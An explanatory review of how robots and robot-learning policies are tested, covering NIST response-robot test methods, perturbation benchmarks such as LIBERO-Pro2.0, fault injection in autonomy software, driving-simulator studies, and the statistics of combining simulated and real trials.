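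The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develops tests for response robots, which emergency workers send by remote control into places too dangerous for people. It standardises these tests through ASTM International. Each test uses a simple physical apparatus to represent part of the job. In the sustained-speed test in NIST's *Standard Test Methods For Response Robots* (2021), the robot drives repeated laps along a 24-metre line on the ground, going round an obstacle, such as a cone or a crate, near each end. *ASTM E2827-11* (2011) specifies a floor of crossing ramps that tip the robot forwards, backwards and sideways, in three sizes for robots meant for different kinds of emergency. Jacoff's *Standard Test Methods for Response Robots* (2021) describes a dexterity test in which the robot holds a peg in its gripper and has to touch or enter oversized holes with it throughout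 the arm's reach.

Searching a collapsed building requires speed, stability and reach at the same time. But no two buildings collapse alike, so if one robot searched a school and another a warehouse, nobody could tell which robot was better. Each test apparatus isolates one requirement, and NIST wants it to be inexpensive and easy to build in any country. NIST notes that laboratories can then compare their results directly, even if they tested at different places and times.

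The procedure removes other sources of variation. NIST tells testers to keep the robot's configuration the same for the whole suite, typically more than 20 tests. A team can't fit a long arm for the reaching test and take it off before the ramps, so the scores show the drawbacks of each design choice. The operator works out of sight and hearing of the robot and must be an expert, so that the results reflect the best the robot can do.

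To claim 80% reliability with 80% confidence, NIST requires at least 10 repetitions with no faults, 20 with at most one, or 30 with at most three. A robot whose true success rate is only 80% has an 11% chance of meeting the first standard, a 7% chance of meeting the second and a 12% chance of meeting the third. Each option alone is therefore stricter than necessary, since 80% confidence allows this robot up to a 20% chance of passing. If testers start with 10 repetitions and continue to 20 or 30 when the robot has a fault, its chance of passing at one of the three points is 19.5%. That chance stays under 20% only because the early faults still count in the later totals.

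A robot that passes at 80 per cent reliability may still fail one lap in five, so the tests are useful for choosing between robots but reveal almost nothing about rare, dangerous failures. The scores also depend on a skilled driver. If performance falls only gently as the ramps get steeper, this may be because the driver tested the robot's limits and slowed down. Evaluators of an autonomous robot can use the same ramps, but they have to repeat the tests with the robot's own software in control.

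Once a robot has repeated each test separately, testers combine them. For example, in NIST's *Standard Test Methods for Response Robots* (2022), the robot does its dexterity tasks while standing on ramps. Testers can then compare the results with those from the separate tests to see how much worse the robot performs. According to NIST's description of the programme, the agency also refines the test apparatuses through robot competitions and validates them through exercises at responders' training sites. Validation matters because a robot could do well on tests that have little to do with the job.

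Norris and Patterson (2019), in *System-Level Testing and Evaluation Plan for Field Robots*, extend the stepwise approach to robots that steer themselves. Their robot starts on a clear path, then meets stationary obstacles, moving ones and a mixture. Testers next make the mission more complex, and then the terrain. If the robot fails because of a design flaw, they stop and send it back to the designers. This is an efficient way to find flaws. Testers learn at which step the robot failed, but because they stop there, they can't tell whether the next step would have made its performance slightly worse or caused it to collapse.

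### Small changes to familiar tasks

Physical courses are slow to run, and most research on test environments for robots relies on simulation. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues, 2026), a review of 247 papers on robot testing, counted 43 that dealt mainly with simulated tests and 13 that dealt mainly with real-world tests.

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) builds on LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tabletop tasks for a robot arm, such as putting a bowl on a plate or two coffee pots on a stove. Many policies now succeed in more than 90% of attempts, but some of this success seems to depend on familiarity with the tasks. When the researchers removed the object the arm was meant to pick up, the arm still moved as if to grasp it. It also moved almost exactly as before when they replaced the instruction with meaningless tokens.

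The benchmark changes the conditions but keeps the goal and the criterion for success. It includes 22 kinds of change that testers make before the robot starts, such as a displaced camera or a reworded instruction. Another 20 happen during the task, such as a container that moves after the robot has picked up the object meant for it. The researchers reviewed videos of every altered task in six rounds and corrected or removed tasks that no longer made sense. This review is necessary because testers can't learn anything about a robot from its failure at an impossible task.

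They then tested 17 policies on eight of the tasks. Success rates ranged from 63.8 to 98.5% under normal conditions, but fell to 33.9–71.2% when the scene changed before the task and 35.3–81.8% when it changed during the task. The table gives the success rates of five policies, in percent.

| Policy | Normal conditions | Changed beforehand | Changed during the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 98.5 | 68.7 | 81.8 |
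| FastWAM | 97.8 | 55.9 | 70.1 |
| MolmoAct2 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 76.9 |
| π0.5 | 93.3 | 66.7 | 73.8 |
| π0 | 63.8 | 38.6 | 35.3 |

FastWAM beats π0.5 by 4.5 points under normal conditions but does worse under both kinds of change. On the two tasks from LIBERO's set of long tasks, however, FastWAM still does better when conditions change during a task, with a success rate of about 72% against 59%. π0.5's overall lead comes from the other six tasks. A different choice of eight tasks might have produced a different order, so it is safer to conclude that success under normal conditions is a poor guide to success under changed conditions.

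The averages also hide some near-total collapses. One of the advance changes affects timing, for example by adding a fixed delay or altering how often the robot receives commands. It reduced 15 of the 17 policies to 5% or less, while X-VLA kept 71.7% and LingBot-VA 86.7%. Because there are 22 changes, even a fall to zero on this one lowers a policy's average by less than five points. For someone who plans to run a robot over a slow connection, the timing result matters far more than the average.

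The timing of a change also matters. LingBot-VA succeeded in only 6.3% of attempts when the testers displaced the camera beforehand, but in 60.8% when the camera moved during the task. The benchmark's definitions suggest a reason. When the camera is displaced beforehand, it stays displaced for the whole attempt, so the robot never has its familiar view. When the camera moves during the task, the robot starts with the normal view and some of the movements are temporary, so it may locate the objects before the view changes or continue once the view returns to normal. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* does not test this explanation, which is probably incomplete because LingBot-VA never succeeded on two of the eight tasks in either version.

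Moving the container had the opposite effect. LingBot-VA succeeded in 56.7% of attempts when the container was in an unfamiliar position from the start, but in only 29.2% when it moved after the robot had picked up the object, because the robot then had to abandon a movement it had already planned. Testers who tried only one version of each change would have overestimated success on the untested version for one change and underestimated it for the other.

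*IndustrialVLA-Bench* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between normal and altered conditions in six released systems. It used LIBERO-Plus, an earlier collection of altered LIBERO tasks that varies the camera, robot, lighting, background, image noise and layout. Under normal conditions, all six systems scored between 96.52% and 98.10%, a spread of 1.58 points. The spread was 14.62 points on the altered tasks and 31.08 points with reworded instructions, which came from a separate benchmark. The researchers considered only three of the six evaluations close enough to the official procedure for strict comparison. Of those three, π0.5 had the lowest normal score by a small margin but the highest score on the altered tasks, with 85.3% against about 70.7% for FastWAM. That makes the reversal between these two systems more credible, although both studies use LIBERO's tasks.

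The two benchmarks produced very different results for camera changes. π0.5 succeeded in 70.6% of attempts with LIBERO-Plus's camera changes, but in none with the fixed camera displacements of *LIBERO-Pro2.0*. The research groups may have used different versions of π0.5, and the camera changes were not the same. Neither figure is a general measure of how well π0.5 performs with a moved camera. Placing such results on a degradation curve requires the size of each change in degrees or centimetres, as in the RoboCasa-Shift kitchen study.

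### Worn and drifting joints

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* leaves mass, friction and stiffness unchanged, so it does not test worn robots. *Taming VLAs Under Robot Execution Errors* (Lee, Baek and colleagues, 2026) simulates wear in a benchmark called RoboStress. The benchmark models four reasons why a joint may not move as commanded: friction, slack in the gears, flexing under load, and errors in allowing for the arm's own weight. When a motor with slack gears reverses, for instance, it turns a little before the arm follows. If the slack is B degrees on either side, the joint's angle can be off by up to B degrees, in a direction that depends on which way the joint last moved. Earlier tests added random noise to the commands, which does not reproduce this dependence on past movement.

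Each effect has a severity factor, where 1 is the ordinary setting. The researchers combine the effects into seven scenarios. One simulates a heavy payload, which makes the joints flex more while the gripper holds an object. Two simulate temperature drift by steadily raising the friction or the slack during the task. The other four simulate ageing, either in the gears alone or in both gears and bearings, and two of these are confined to a single joint, the shoulder or the elbow. If a policy copes with a worn elbow but not with a worn shoulder, its makers know to inspect the shoulder more often.

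Comparable tests on physical robots are hard to arrange because they require many arms in different states of wear, and extreme settings can damage the hardware. Lee and colleagues tested two physical arms of the same model with different histories of use. Their method compares the movement the policy commanded with the one the arm made. If the command was 10 millimetres and the arm moved 8, the method trains the policy towards a command of 12 in that situation. This raised average success by more than 30 percentage points on each arm with both policies they tried. The method learns only from the mismatch between command and movement, so a gain that large suggests the mismatch had caused many of the original failures. The test shows that the problem exists outside simulation, but two arms are far too few to show how performance declines with wear.

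### Invalid data inside the robot

A robot can also fail because one part of its software sends bad data to another. *Robustness Testing of Autonomy Software* (Hutchison, Zizyte and colleagues, 2018) describes how engineers at Carnegie Mellon University tested for this in a programme called Automated Stress Testing for Autonomy Architectures (ASTAA). Over five years they tested 17 systems, including humanoid robots, industrial arms, and unmanned aircraft, ground vehicles and boats.

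A robot's software is usually made up of separate components that send each other messages, such as speed readings and planned positions. ASTAA intercepted messages while the robot or a simulation of it was running, replaced a value with an invalid one and passed the message on. It chose the invalid values from a list of those known to cause problems, such as infinity or "not a number" (NaN), which software produces when a calculation has no valid result. It left all other data unchanged, so the robot otherwise kept working normally. Meanwhile, a monitor checked whether any component had crashed or frozen, and whether the robot had broken a safety rule such as a speed limit.

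One vehicle accelerated without limit when its speed reading became NaN ("not a number"). Its software checked whether the current speed exceeded the speed limit, but any such comparison with NaN is false, so the check never detected excess speed. Another vehicle had a fault that appeared only in reverse, because the software compared a negative speed with a positive limit.

Hutchison and colleagues analysed more than 150 faults from 11 projects. About 69% showed up as crashes or freezes. In one system with written safety rules, however, 64% of the faults broke those rules without causing a crash or a freeze, so a tester who watched only for crashes would have missed most of them. One bad value in one field was enough to trigger 42% of all the faults. A system that fails this way is not degrading gracefully, but the remedy is often simple. The researchers judged that checking individual values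 would have prevented 58 faults and checking that related values agree would have prevented 40. Only 14 faults would have escaped such checks.

Hutchison and colleagues suggest several reasons why ordinary testing had missed these faults, though the evidence here is weaker because they did not directly compare their method with others. People who write tests tend to forget abnormal inputs. Many faults also appear only when the software is already in a particular state. Of the 133 faults the researchers could classify this way, 74 required other, normal messages before or after the bad one. A test that sends one bad value to an idle component would miss those faults, and a random message generator would rarely produce the right combination of values.

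Sometimes the developers didn't believe the input could occur. ASTAA found that a robot arm could receive an unlimited negative angle and strike its own base. The developers dismissed the case as implausible, but a few weeks later they accidentally triggered it on the real robot. This badly damaged an expensive tool at the end of the arm, and they then fixed the fault.

The list of bad values omits wrong but plausible timestamps, which matter in unfamiliar conditions. The researchers often left timestamps unchanged because the software usually rejected messages with invalid ones, and this masked deeper faults. On Ingenuity's sixth flight, the timestamps were wrong but looked valid, so the software accepted them. To find such faults, testers also have to inject believable errors, such as a clock that runs slightly late.

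### What a failure proves and what a pass leaves open

If a team claims that its vehicle never exceeds the speed limit, a single run in which a NaN reading causes it to speed can disprove the claim. Tests can also refute claims about success rates, but this takes more trials. In both cases, the failure has to come from the robot, not from broken test equipment or an impossible task.

Controlled tests can also help to locate the cause of a failure. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* includes two versions of a policy called OpenVLA-OFT. Both use an external camera, and one also uses a camera on the robot's wrist. I averaged their published scores over the four sets of tasks. When testers displaced the cameras, the version with the wrist camera succeeded in 15% of attempts and the version without it in 65%. When an object blocked the external view, the figures were 66% and 2%. The wrist camera apparently helps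 when the external view is blocked but hurts performance when the cameras are displaced. The versions may differ in other ways, but engineers have a specific explanation to test. A failure in the field with both a blocked view and a displaced camera would not have separated the two effects.

Passing a test is much less informative than failing one. A single failure can contradict the claim that a robot copes with unfamiliar conditions, but the claim covers an open-ended range of conditions that no set of tests can exhaust. A policy that passed all 42 kinds of change in *LIBERO-Pro2.0* would still be untested on a slippery object or a worn joint, and a robot that passes on NIST's ramps may sink in mud. Most of the evidence also concerns only one change at a time.

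A published test also loses value as developers train on it. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* trained π0.5 on 800 demonstrations with altered conditions and 800 ordinary ones, then tested it on other tasks with the same five kinds of change. Average success rose from 47.9 to 70.1%. With obstacles in the arm's path it rose from 19.8 to 96.3%, but with displaced cameras only from 8.1 to 20.8%. The improvement is real and would help a robot that often meets obstacles. But obstacles are no longer unfamiliar to this policy, so its 96.3% is poor evidence of how it would handle conditions it hasn't trained on.

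Training on one benchmark's disturbances may not improve a robot policy's performance on another's. OpenVLA-OFT+ was trained on altered tasks from LIBERO-Plus, but on *LIBERO-Pro2.0* it did no better overall than a sister policy trained only on the original tasks. It scored 59.2% against the sister policy's 59.3% when changes were made before the task, and 63.8% against 64.3% when they were made during it.

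### Broader, combined and hidden tests

A broad benchmark makes it harder to succeed by preparing for only a few disturbances. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* tested 42 kinds of change and exposed timing problems that a test of lighting and camera angles would have missed. Breadth helps most when the changes affect different parts of the robot, such as its cameras, clock and joints, while more variations in lighting would add little.

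Tests that combine disturbances can reveal weaknesses that tests of single disturbances miss. π0.5 succeeded in about 77% of attempts when the container moved during the task and in about 65% when the object ended up back on the table partway through. With both disturbances, it succeeded in 22.9% of attempts, compared with the roughly 50% expected if their effects were independent.

However, some of the other combined results look doubtful. π0.5 succeeded in about 20% of attempts when an object blocked the container, but in 73.8% when the testers also displaced the arm's joints. An extra disturbance should hardly help that much, so the combined tests may not have reproduced the single ones exactly. In three further combinations, all five policies scored between 9 and 13%, roughly what they would score if one of the eight tasks remained easy and the other seven became impossible. These low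 scores could reflect a weakness shared by five very different policies, but they could also come from a fault in the test. The six rounds of human review covered the single changes, and the paper describes no similar check of the combinations.

Keeping the test hidden is the most direct way to make sure it is unfamiliar to the robot. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* does this only partly, because it reserves eight tasks for evaluation but publishes all the kinds of change, along with training examples. A stricter arrangement would let an outside body choose the changes and keep them secret until the test. If that body drew 20 kinds of change at random from a large pool and the robot coped with every one, the developers could say with 95% confidence that the robot copes with at least 86% of the kinds in the pool. The testers would need a fresh draw for each new version of the robot, because developers can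 use every score as a hint about what to fix. Even a secret pool contains only the kinds of change that people have thought of, so it could omit a hazard such as a drifting fishing net.

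## What can simulation show, and when can it be trusted?

The kitchen and tabletop benchmarks ran in simulation, so their results directly describe only simulated robots. How far they apply to physical robots depends on the simulator and on the conclusion testers want to draw.

Simulation allows far more trials than a laboratory could run. Mullins and colleagues simulated 400,000 underwater missions, which would have kept one real vehicle at sea for more than 45 years if each took an hour. A simulator can also repeat a scene exactly, which is how the kitchen study got its matched pairs. And testers can simulate scenes that would be too dangerous to stage with real people. In one simulated test in Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), a two-armed robot received the instruction "Quick, grab the red block!" while a person's hand was within reach,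 and its gripper touched the hand.

### Where simulation and reality diverge

Robots often behave differently in simulation than in the physical world, which roboticists call the sim-to-real gap or reality gap. *Simulation-Based Testing and Runtime Monitoring for Autonomous Robotic Systems* (MazraehKhatiri, 2026) treats this gap as the main obstacle to finding critical failures before a robot goes into service.

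Contact between objects is a common cause of simulation error. When a gripper closes on something soft, small errors in the simulated friction or stiffness can determine whether the object slips. Zhang, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions*, tried to simulate a robot arm packing a plush sloth into a box. In IsaacLab, NVIDIA's general-purpose simulator, they could not get the toy to deform stably enough for the arm to finish the task.

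Appearance matters too, because many policies use camera images to choose actions. In another of their tasks, the simulated arm pushed a block differently when the scene had the colours of a phone camera rather than the robot's own cameras.

Simulated sensors are often more reliable than real ones. A simulator that delivers every picture on time and with the right timestamp could not have reproduced the timing fault on Ingenuity's sixth flight. People are probably even harder to simulate, because they respond to what the robot does, and each responds differently.

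Even a perfect simulator's results would sometimes differ from those of real trials, because a simulator can at best predict how often a robot will succeed in a scene, not the result of a single attempt. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, point out that repeated real trials from the same starting point can end differently, because slight changes in lighting or an object's position can change the outcome. They therefore ran each simulated trial from 20 starting points within a two-centimetre square around the real one and averaged the scores.

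### Elephants and painted walls

Simulation can reveal a good deal even when it isn't very realistic, provided that testers compare one simulated scene with another. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) did this with seven research driving models in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. *Why Researchers Are Making Self-Driving Cars Run Over Elephants* (Prada, 2026) describes some of the scenes for a general audience: an elephant crossing the street, a playground slide blocking traffic, and a wall painted to look like more road.

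*Fail2Drive* contains 100 pairs of routes, about 219 metres long on average. Both routes in a pair have the same road, traffic and destination. One contains a standard CARLA hazard, such as a pedestrian who steps into the road, and the other an altered version, such as an animal in the pedestrian's place. There are 17 kinds of altered scene. Each model drove the routes with three random seeds.

The table gives the success rates, in percent, of the four strongest models and of a rule-based driver that receives exact information from the simulator.

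| Driver | Standard routes | Altered routes |
|---|---|---|
| HiP-AD | 70.7 | 56.7 |
| SimLingo | 79.3 | 55.0 |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5 | 61.1 |
| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0 | 58.0 |
| Rule-based driver | 97.0 | 95.3 |

The rule-based driver did almost as well on the altered routes as on the standard ones, so the altered routes could still be completed. Gerstenecker and colleagues report an average relative drop of 22.8% for the seven learned models. *BLUE* (2026), a later paper on driving models, gives the formula as 100(M_gen − M_ID)/M_ID, where M_ID is the score on the standard routes and M_gen the score on the altered ones. The models' average success rate fell by 15 percentage points, from about 63% to 48%.

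The walls had the largest effect. On a scale that combines the success rate with a driving score, the four strongest models scored close to 100 on the matching standard routes and zero when a wall blocked the road. In four cases out of five, the wall showed a full-size picture of a road, which some models treated as real. SimLingo planned a path along the pictured road and identified a vehicle in the picture. But the pictures can't be the whole explanation, because a score of zero implies that the models also failed at the wall without a road on it. PlanT 2.0 failed as well, although it receives object positions from the simulator and doesn't rely on camera images.

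The animals caused much less trouble than the headline suggests. In the group of scenes that includes them, where something unfamiliar requires the car to brake, the four models' combined score fell by only 7.2% on average. The models handled deer and zebras, whose legs look somewhat like a person's, better than pigs and crocodiles. The drop was 53.6% in scenes that required unfamiliar behaviour, such as stopping and waiting at a completely blocked road. In these scenes the models usually kept following the lane. This is the study's most worrying result for graceful degradation, because stopping would often have been safe and the models rarely stopped.

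Both routes in a pair are simulated, and the models learned to drive in CARLA, so the comparison doesn't depend much on how realistic CARLA is. It is good evidence that these models rely on familiar cues. For example, PlanT 2.0 scored 100 at construction sites with traffic cones, but zero when the researchers removed the cones and left only the large warning sign.

The study doesn't give a failure rate for any real road. Gerstenecker and colleagues accept that robustness in CARLA doesn't guarantee robustness in the real world, but they argue that it is a prerequisite. That is plausible for models trained in CARLA, but less convincing for a car trained on real footage, which might fail in CARLA only because the graphics differ from that footage. The results are therefore weak evidence about the commercial cars that Prada also discusses.

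### Ranking policies

Testers use simulators for three increasingly demanding purposes: to rank policies, to estimate a policy's real success rate, and to predict performance in conditions that nobody has tested physically. To rank policies, a simulator has to get only their order right, not their success rates. If three policies succeed in 50, 60 and 70% of real trials, a simulator that gives them 20, 40 and 60% ranks them correctly, even though its estimates are up to 30 percentage points too low.

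Researchers usually report two measures of agreement. The Pearson correlation is 1 if the simulated and real success rates lie on a rising straight line, as they do in this example. The mean maximum rank violation counts errors in the order and weights them by how much they matter. For n policies with real success rates R₁ to Rₙ, it is

(1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| vᵢⱼ,

where vᵢⱼ is 1 if the simulator puts policies i and j in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. Confusing a 70% policy with a 69% one adds almost nothing, while confusing it with a 30% policy adds a lot.

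Zhang and colleagues built a simulator to match a real robot arm and its surroundings. They scanned the table, the arm and each object with a phone, and software turned the recordings into a three-dimensional scene made of many small coloured blobs. This technique, Gaussian splatting, can produce realistic images from any viewpoint, including that of a camera on the robot's moving wrist. The researchers adjusted the colours to match the robot's cameras. They modelled each object as masses joined by springs, and tuned the springs until the object moved as it did in a video of a person handling it.

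Zhang and colleagues then tested four types of policy, at several stages of training, from the same starting positions in simulation and reality. The policies had learned only from real demonstrations. The table shows the correlation between simulated and real success rates for their full simulator, two versions with a part removed, and IsaacLab.

| Simulator | Packing the toy | Threading a rope through a clip | Pushing a block |
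|---|---|---|---|
| Full version | 0.944 | 0.901 | 0.915 |
| Without colour matching | 0.805 | 0.714 | 0.529 |
| Without tuned physics | 0.694 | 0.832 | 0.905 |
| IsaacLab | not possible | 0.237 | 0.649 |

The full simulator ranked policies well enough to help developers choose between training stages. For example, one toy-packing policy did best after 5,000 training steps and much worse after 7,000, both in simulation and on the real arm. But the real success rates are uncertain because each comes from only 16 to 27 trials. For a policy that succeeds half the time, the standard error is about 10 to 12 percentage points, so neither the simulator nor the physical trials could reliably distinguish two policies of similar quality.

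Google DeepMind ranked robot policies using Veo, a model that generates video, instead of a physics simulator. It first trained Veo further on recordings of robots. The modified Veo takes images from the robot's four cameras and the movements the policy has chosen, and predicts what the cameras will see next. The policy then reacts to the predicted images, and the cycle repeats for eight seconds. A person watches the resulting video and judges whether the robot succeeded. Such a model, called a world model, saves researchers from having to build every object in three dimensions and estimate its friction, but the video is not guaranteed to obey physics. In one case, an object appeared out of nowhere while the gripper was handling something else.

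Even so, the video model accurately ranked eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy across 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Altogether, Google DeepMind checked the model's predictions against more than 1,600 real trials. The tasks mostly involved picking things up and putting them down, and errors have little time to build up in eight seconds. Ranking policies accurately on such short tasks is only weak evidence that the method would work for an hour-long search.

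### Estimating a real success rate

A correct ranking isn't enough for someone who needs to know whether a robot succeeds in 60% or 90% of attempts. The video model's success rates were lower than the real ones. In the Gaussian-splatting study, simulated success rates for two combinations of task and policy followed the real trend during training but at the wrong level. Testers can correct such errors by running some of the scenes both in simulation and physically.

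Badithela and colleagues adapted a statistical method for this, known as prediction-powered inference. Testers simulate N scenes and run a further n scenes both ways. The estimate of the real success rate is

(1/N) Σ Fⱼ + (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − fᵢ),

where Fⱼ is the score in each simulation-only scene, and Yᵢ and fᵢ are the real and simulated scores in each paired scene. The first term is the simulator's average, and the second corrects it by the average error on the pairs.

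Suppose a robot succeeds in 80% of simulated attempts over 1,000 scenes. In 40 scenes run both ways, it succeeds in 65% of real attempts and 78% of simulated ones. The simulator overestimates success by 13 points in those 40 scenes, so the estimated real success rate over the 1,000 scenes is 80 − 13 = 67%. This is slightly higher than the 65% from the real trials alone because the 40 scenes were a little harder in simulation than the 1,000 (78% success against 80%).

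The estimate may also be more precise than one from real trials alone, but this depends on the simulator. Its variance is

Var(F)/N + Var(Y − f)/n,

whereas that of the real average is Var(Y)/n. With 1,000 simulated scenes the first term is tiny. The combination therefore helps if the difference between the real and simulated scores varies less from scene to scene than the real scores do. In practice, the simulated robot has to struggle in roughly the same scenes as the real one. A constant error does no harm, because the correction removes it. A simulator that is 13 points too optimistic everywhere is more useful than one that has the right average but fails in the wrong scenes.

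In the example, the 40 real trials alone have a standard error of about 7.5 points, which gives a rough 95% interval of 50 to 80%. Assume that each simulated score is an average over several runs, and that these scores have a standard deviation of 30 points. If the real and simulated scores have a correlation of 0.7, the standard error of the combined estimate is about 5.5 points, and the interval narrows to 56 to 78%. If the correlation is only 0.2, the standard error rises to about 8.1 points, which is worse than using the real trials alone. With these numbers, adding the simulator reduces the standard error only if the correlation is above about 0.33. At a correlation of 0.7, even a million extra simulated scenes would reduce the standard error only from 5.5 points to 5.4. After that, only more real trials or a better simulator can narrow the interval.

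Badithela and colleagues tried the method on a robot arm with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They used stricter intervals that remain valid for small samples, and a version of the estimator that uses the data more efficiently by pooling the paired scenes with the others. They tested one policy, which had learned only to put a tomato on a plate, on the other objects. With 60 paired objects and 700 simulated ones, the correlation averaged 0.72, and the interval was 14.4% narrower than with real trials alone. Matching it without simulation would have taken roughly 75 to 80 real trials instead of 60. For a second policy, π0, the correlation was 0.59, and simulation reduced the number of real trials needed by a little over 20%.

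Those savings are modest, and for π0 they depended on one of the four starting positions, which was difficult both in simulation and in reality. When the researchers left that position out, the correlation fell from 0.59 to about −0.05 and the savings disappeared. The simulator seems to have distinguished the difficult position from the easy ones but failed to predict which objects would cause trouble within the easy ones. Before a team runs thousands of simulated trials, it should check the correlation on a few pairs of simulated and real trials from the conditions that matter.

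The correction also can't fix a poor definition of success. *Beyond Binary Success* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a similar use of paired trials, notes that standard benchmarks often report more than 95% success at grasping but rarely check whether the robot holds the right part of the object. When the paper's own simulated tests checked this, the best policy succeeded only 80% of the time. If testers count any grasp as a success, both in simulation and on the real robot, they will get a precise estimate of how often the robot grasps the object, but not of how often it grasps the right part.

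The most important assumption behind Badithela and colleagues' guarantee is that the paired and simulated scenes are random draws from the conditions in which the robot will work. Otherwise the average error on the pairs may not match the average error elsewhere. Suppose the 40 pairs all came from corridors with clear air, and a fire service wants to know how the robot will do in smoke. The simulator predicts 60% in smoke, so the testers subtract 13 points and report 47%. But if real smoke interferes with the laser scanner in a way the simulator doesn't model, the true rate might be 10%. Running more simulations of smoke would narrow the interval around 47% without correcting the error.

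True random sampling is difficult even in familiar conditions. Badithela and colleagues had no list of all the objects a robot might meet, so they treated their own 120 objects as an approximation. They also removed simulated objects, such as plates, that had no counterpart among the real ones. Testers may prefer paired scenes that are easy to set up, and these are likely to be easier for the robot too. Forty pairs are also too few to calibrate the rate of a rare collision, because the real trials will probably contain none.

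### Predicting conditions nobody has tried

Testers need the simulator to be accurate in unfamiliar conditions, where they have no physical results to correct it. They can check its accuracy by using it to predict the result of a physical trial before running the trial.

Google DeepMind's researchers used a video model, Veo, to predict how robot policies would cope with four kinds of change to a scene. An image editor altered the overhead camera's view, for example by adding a coloured cloth, a small or large distracting soft toy, or a new object for the robot to pick up. Another version of Veo filled in the views from the other three cameras. The researchers then rebuilt the edited scenes as closely as they could with real objects. For the best policy, the model predicted that the soft toys would reduce success least, a new background more, and a new object most, and the physical trials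 largely agreed. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, but it was based on very few conditions. The videos also showed possible reasons for the robot's failures. In one, the robot was told to put a pink brush in a bowl but reached for a banana.

The result is encouraging, but the changes were unfamiliar mainly to the policy, not to the simulator. Veo had learned from a huge collection of ordinary videos, which probably include plenty of brushes, toys and tablecloths. Footage of a smoke-filled stairwell from a robot's wrist is much rarer. The simulator was also least informative about new objects, where the robots were weakest, because all the policies did badly and it was hard to tell which was best.

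The same system found unsafe behaviour. Besides the robot that touched the person's hand, one closed a laptop with scissors still on it. When the researchers recreated these scenes with props, the physical robot did the same things. The simulator is therefore a useful source of warnings, because testers can confirm each one with a careful physical trial. But confirming these warnings doesn't show how many dangers the simulator missed. To find out, testers would also have to recreate a sample of the scenes in which the simulated robot behaved safely.

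Another way to keep simulation close to reality is to start from a real event. MazraehKhatiri's program Surrealist takes the log of a real drone flight and adjusts a simulated scene until the simulated drone flies in much the same way. It then makes the scene harder step by step. ANYbotics, which makes four-legged inspection robots, tried an adapted version for six months. MazraehKhatiri reports that it exposed weaknesses that manual tests had missed, and that the company made it a required check before each software release. Only the starting scene has a physical counterpart, so the evidence becomes less direct with each change.

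*F4R* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds a robot arm's real failures in simulation and trains the arm's policy on variations of them. The retrained policy succeeded in 90% of real trials in unfamiliar conditions, 18.75 percentage points more than a policy that received a comparable amount of ordinary retraining, so the rebuilt scenes must have captured something relevant about the failures. However, as with published benchmarks, scenes that a policy has trained on are no longer an independent test of it.

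### Why replaying recordings is not enough

Testers can avoid unrealistic images by feeding recordings from real sensors into the robot's software. This is an inexpensive way to check, for example, whether a new version still detects the pedestrians the old one did. But a recording doesn't change when the robot makes a different decision, so it can't show what that decision would lead to. That takes a closed-loop test, in which each action affects what the robot meets next.

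The difference matters because errors can compound. Imagine a task with 100 steps and a robot that makes the wrong choice in 1% of familiar situations. In a replay, every step starts from the recorded situation, whatever the robot chose before, so testers expect an average of one error per task. But suppose that in real operation the first error puts the robot in an unfamiliar situation, and every choice after that is wrong. The robot would then average about 37 errors per task. This is a worst case, since many robots can recover from a mistake, but the replay would give the same result whether they could recover or not.

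Patel and Chernova (2026), in *Robots That Take Initiative*, measured the effect for household robots that move objects without being asked, for example by getting out a cereal bowl before breakfast. They tested two existing methods in three simulated households. Their F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, is high only if most of the robot's actions are useful and it takes most of the opportunities to help. In the closed-loop test, a language model played the resident and could accept the robot's action, undo it, or move the object somewhere else. In another version, the resident followed a fixed script and just moved misplaced objects when they were needed.

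| Method | Replay | Closed loop, language model as resident | Closed loop, scripted resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLaTe-PRO | 0.634 | 0.216 | 0.264 |
| STREAK | 0.677 | 0.002 | 0.296 |

STREAK scored better on recorded data but did far worse once the language model could respond. In that test, undoing its mistakes took more actions than STREAK saved, and the difference equaled 160% of the resident's normal workload. Patel and Chernova attribute this to a feedback loop: the robot's mistakes changed the household, which led to more mistakes, and regular retraining on the resulting data didn't break the cycle.

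The drop in the scores probably exaggerates the effect somewhat. When the language model played the resident, even a robot with perfect knowledge of the resident's future actions scored only 0.617, because it couldn't get ahead of several quick actions in a row. A closed-loop score of 0.6 is therefore close to the maximum. The results also depended heavily on the choice of simulated resident. With the scripted resident, STREAK saved about 20% of the work instead of adding to it. Patel and Chernova acknowledge that studies with real users are still needed to validate the language model as a substitute for them. The experiment is strong evidence that replay can mislead, but it isn't a basis for predicting how much a robot would help or annoy a real family.

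Driving offers simpler examples of what replay can miss. In one *Fail2Drive* scene, TransFuser++ correctly detected a vehicle that blocked the road, then drove into it at full speed. In another, it misjudged the angle of a badly parked car but still got past it. A test of its perception on recorded data would have counted the first scene as a success and the second as a failure.

### Validating the simulator

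The Department of Defense recommends extensive use of modelling and simulation for autonomous systems, with data analysis to validate the models. It also lists the unknown performance of black-box software in untested scenarios as a problem. Validating a model means comparing its results with physical ones, so validation can cover only conditions that someone has tested physically.

A simulator may agree with reality in those conditions only because the features it gets wrong happen not to matter there. When Zhang and colleagues deliberately gave the simulated block the wrong friction in the block-pushing task, the correlation with reality hardly changed (0.905 instead of 0.915). When they simplified the springs in the simulated plush toy, the correlation fell from 0.944 to 0.694. A team that validated its simulator only on block pushing might therefore wrongly conclude that rough physics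 is good enough. The study's starting positions also covered roughly the same range as the training data, so even the full simulator's high correlations are evidence only about familiar situations.

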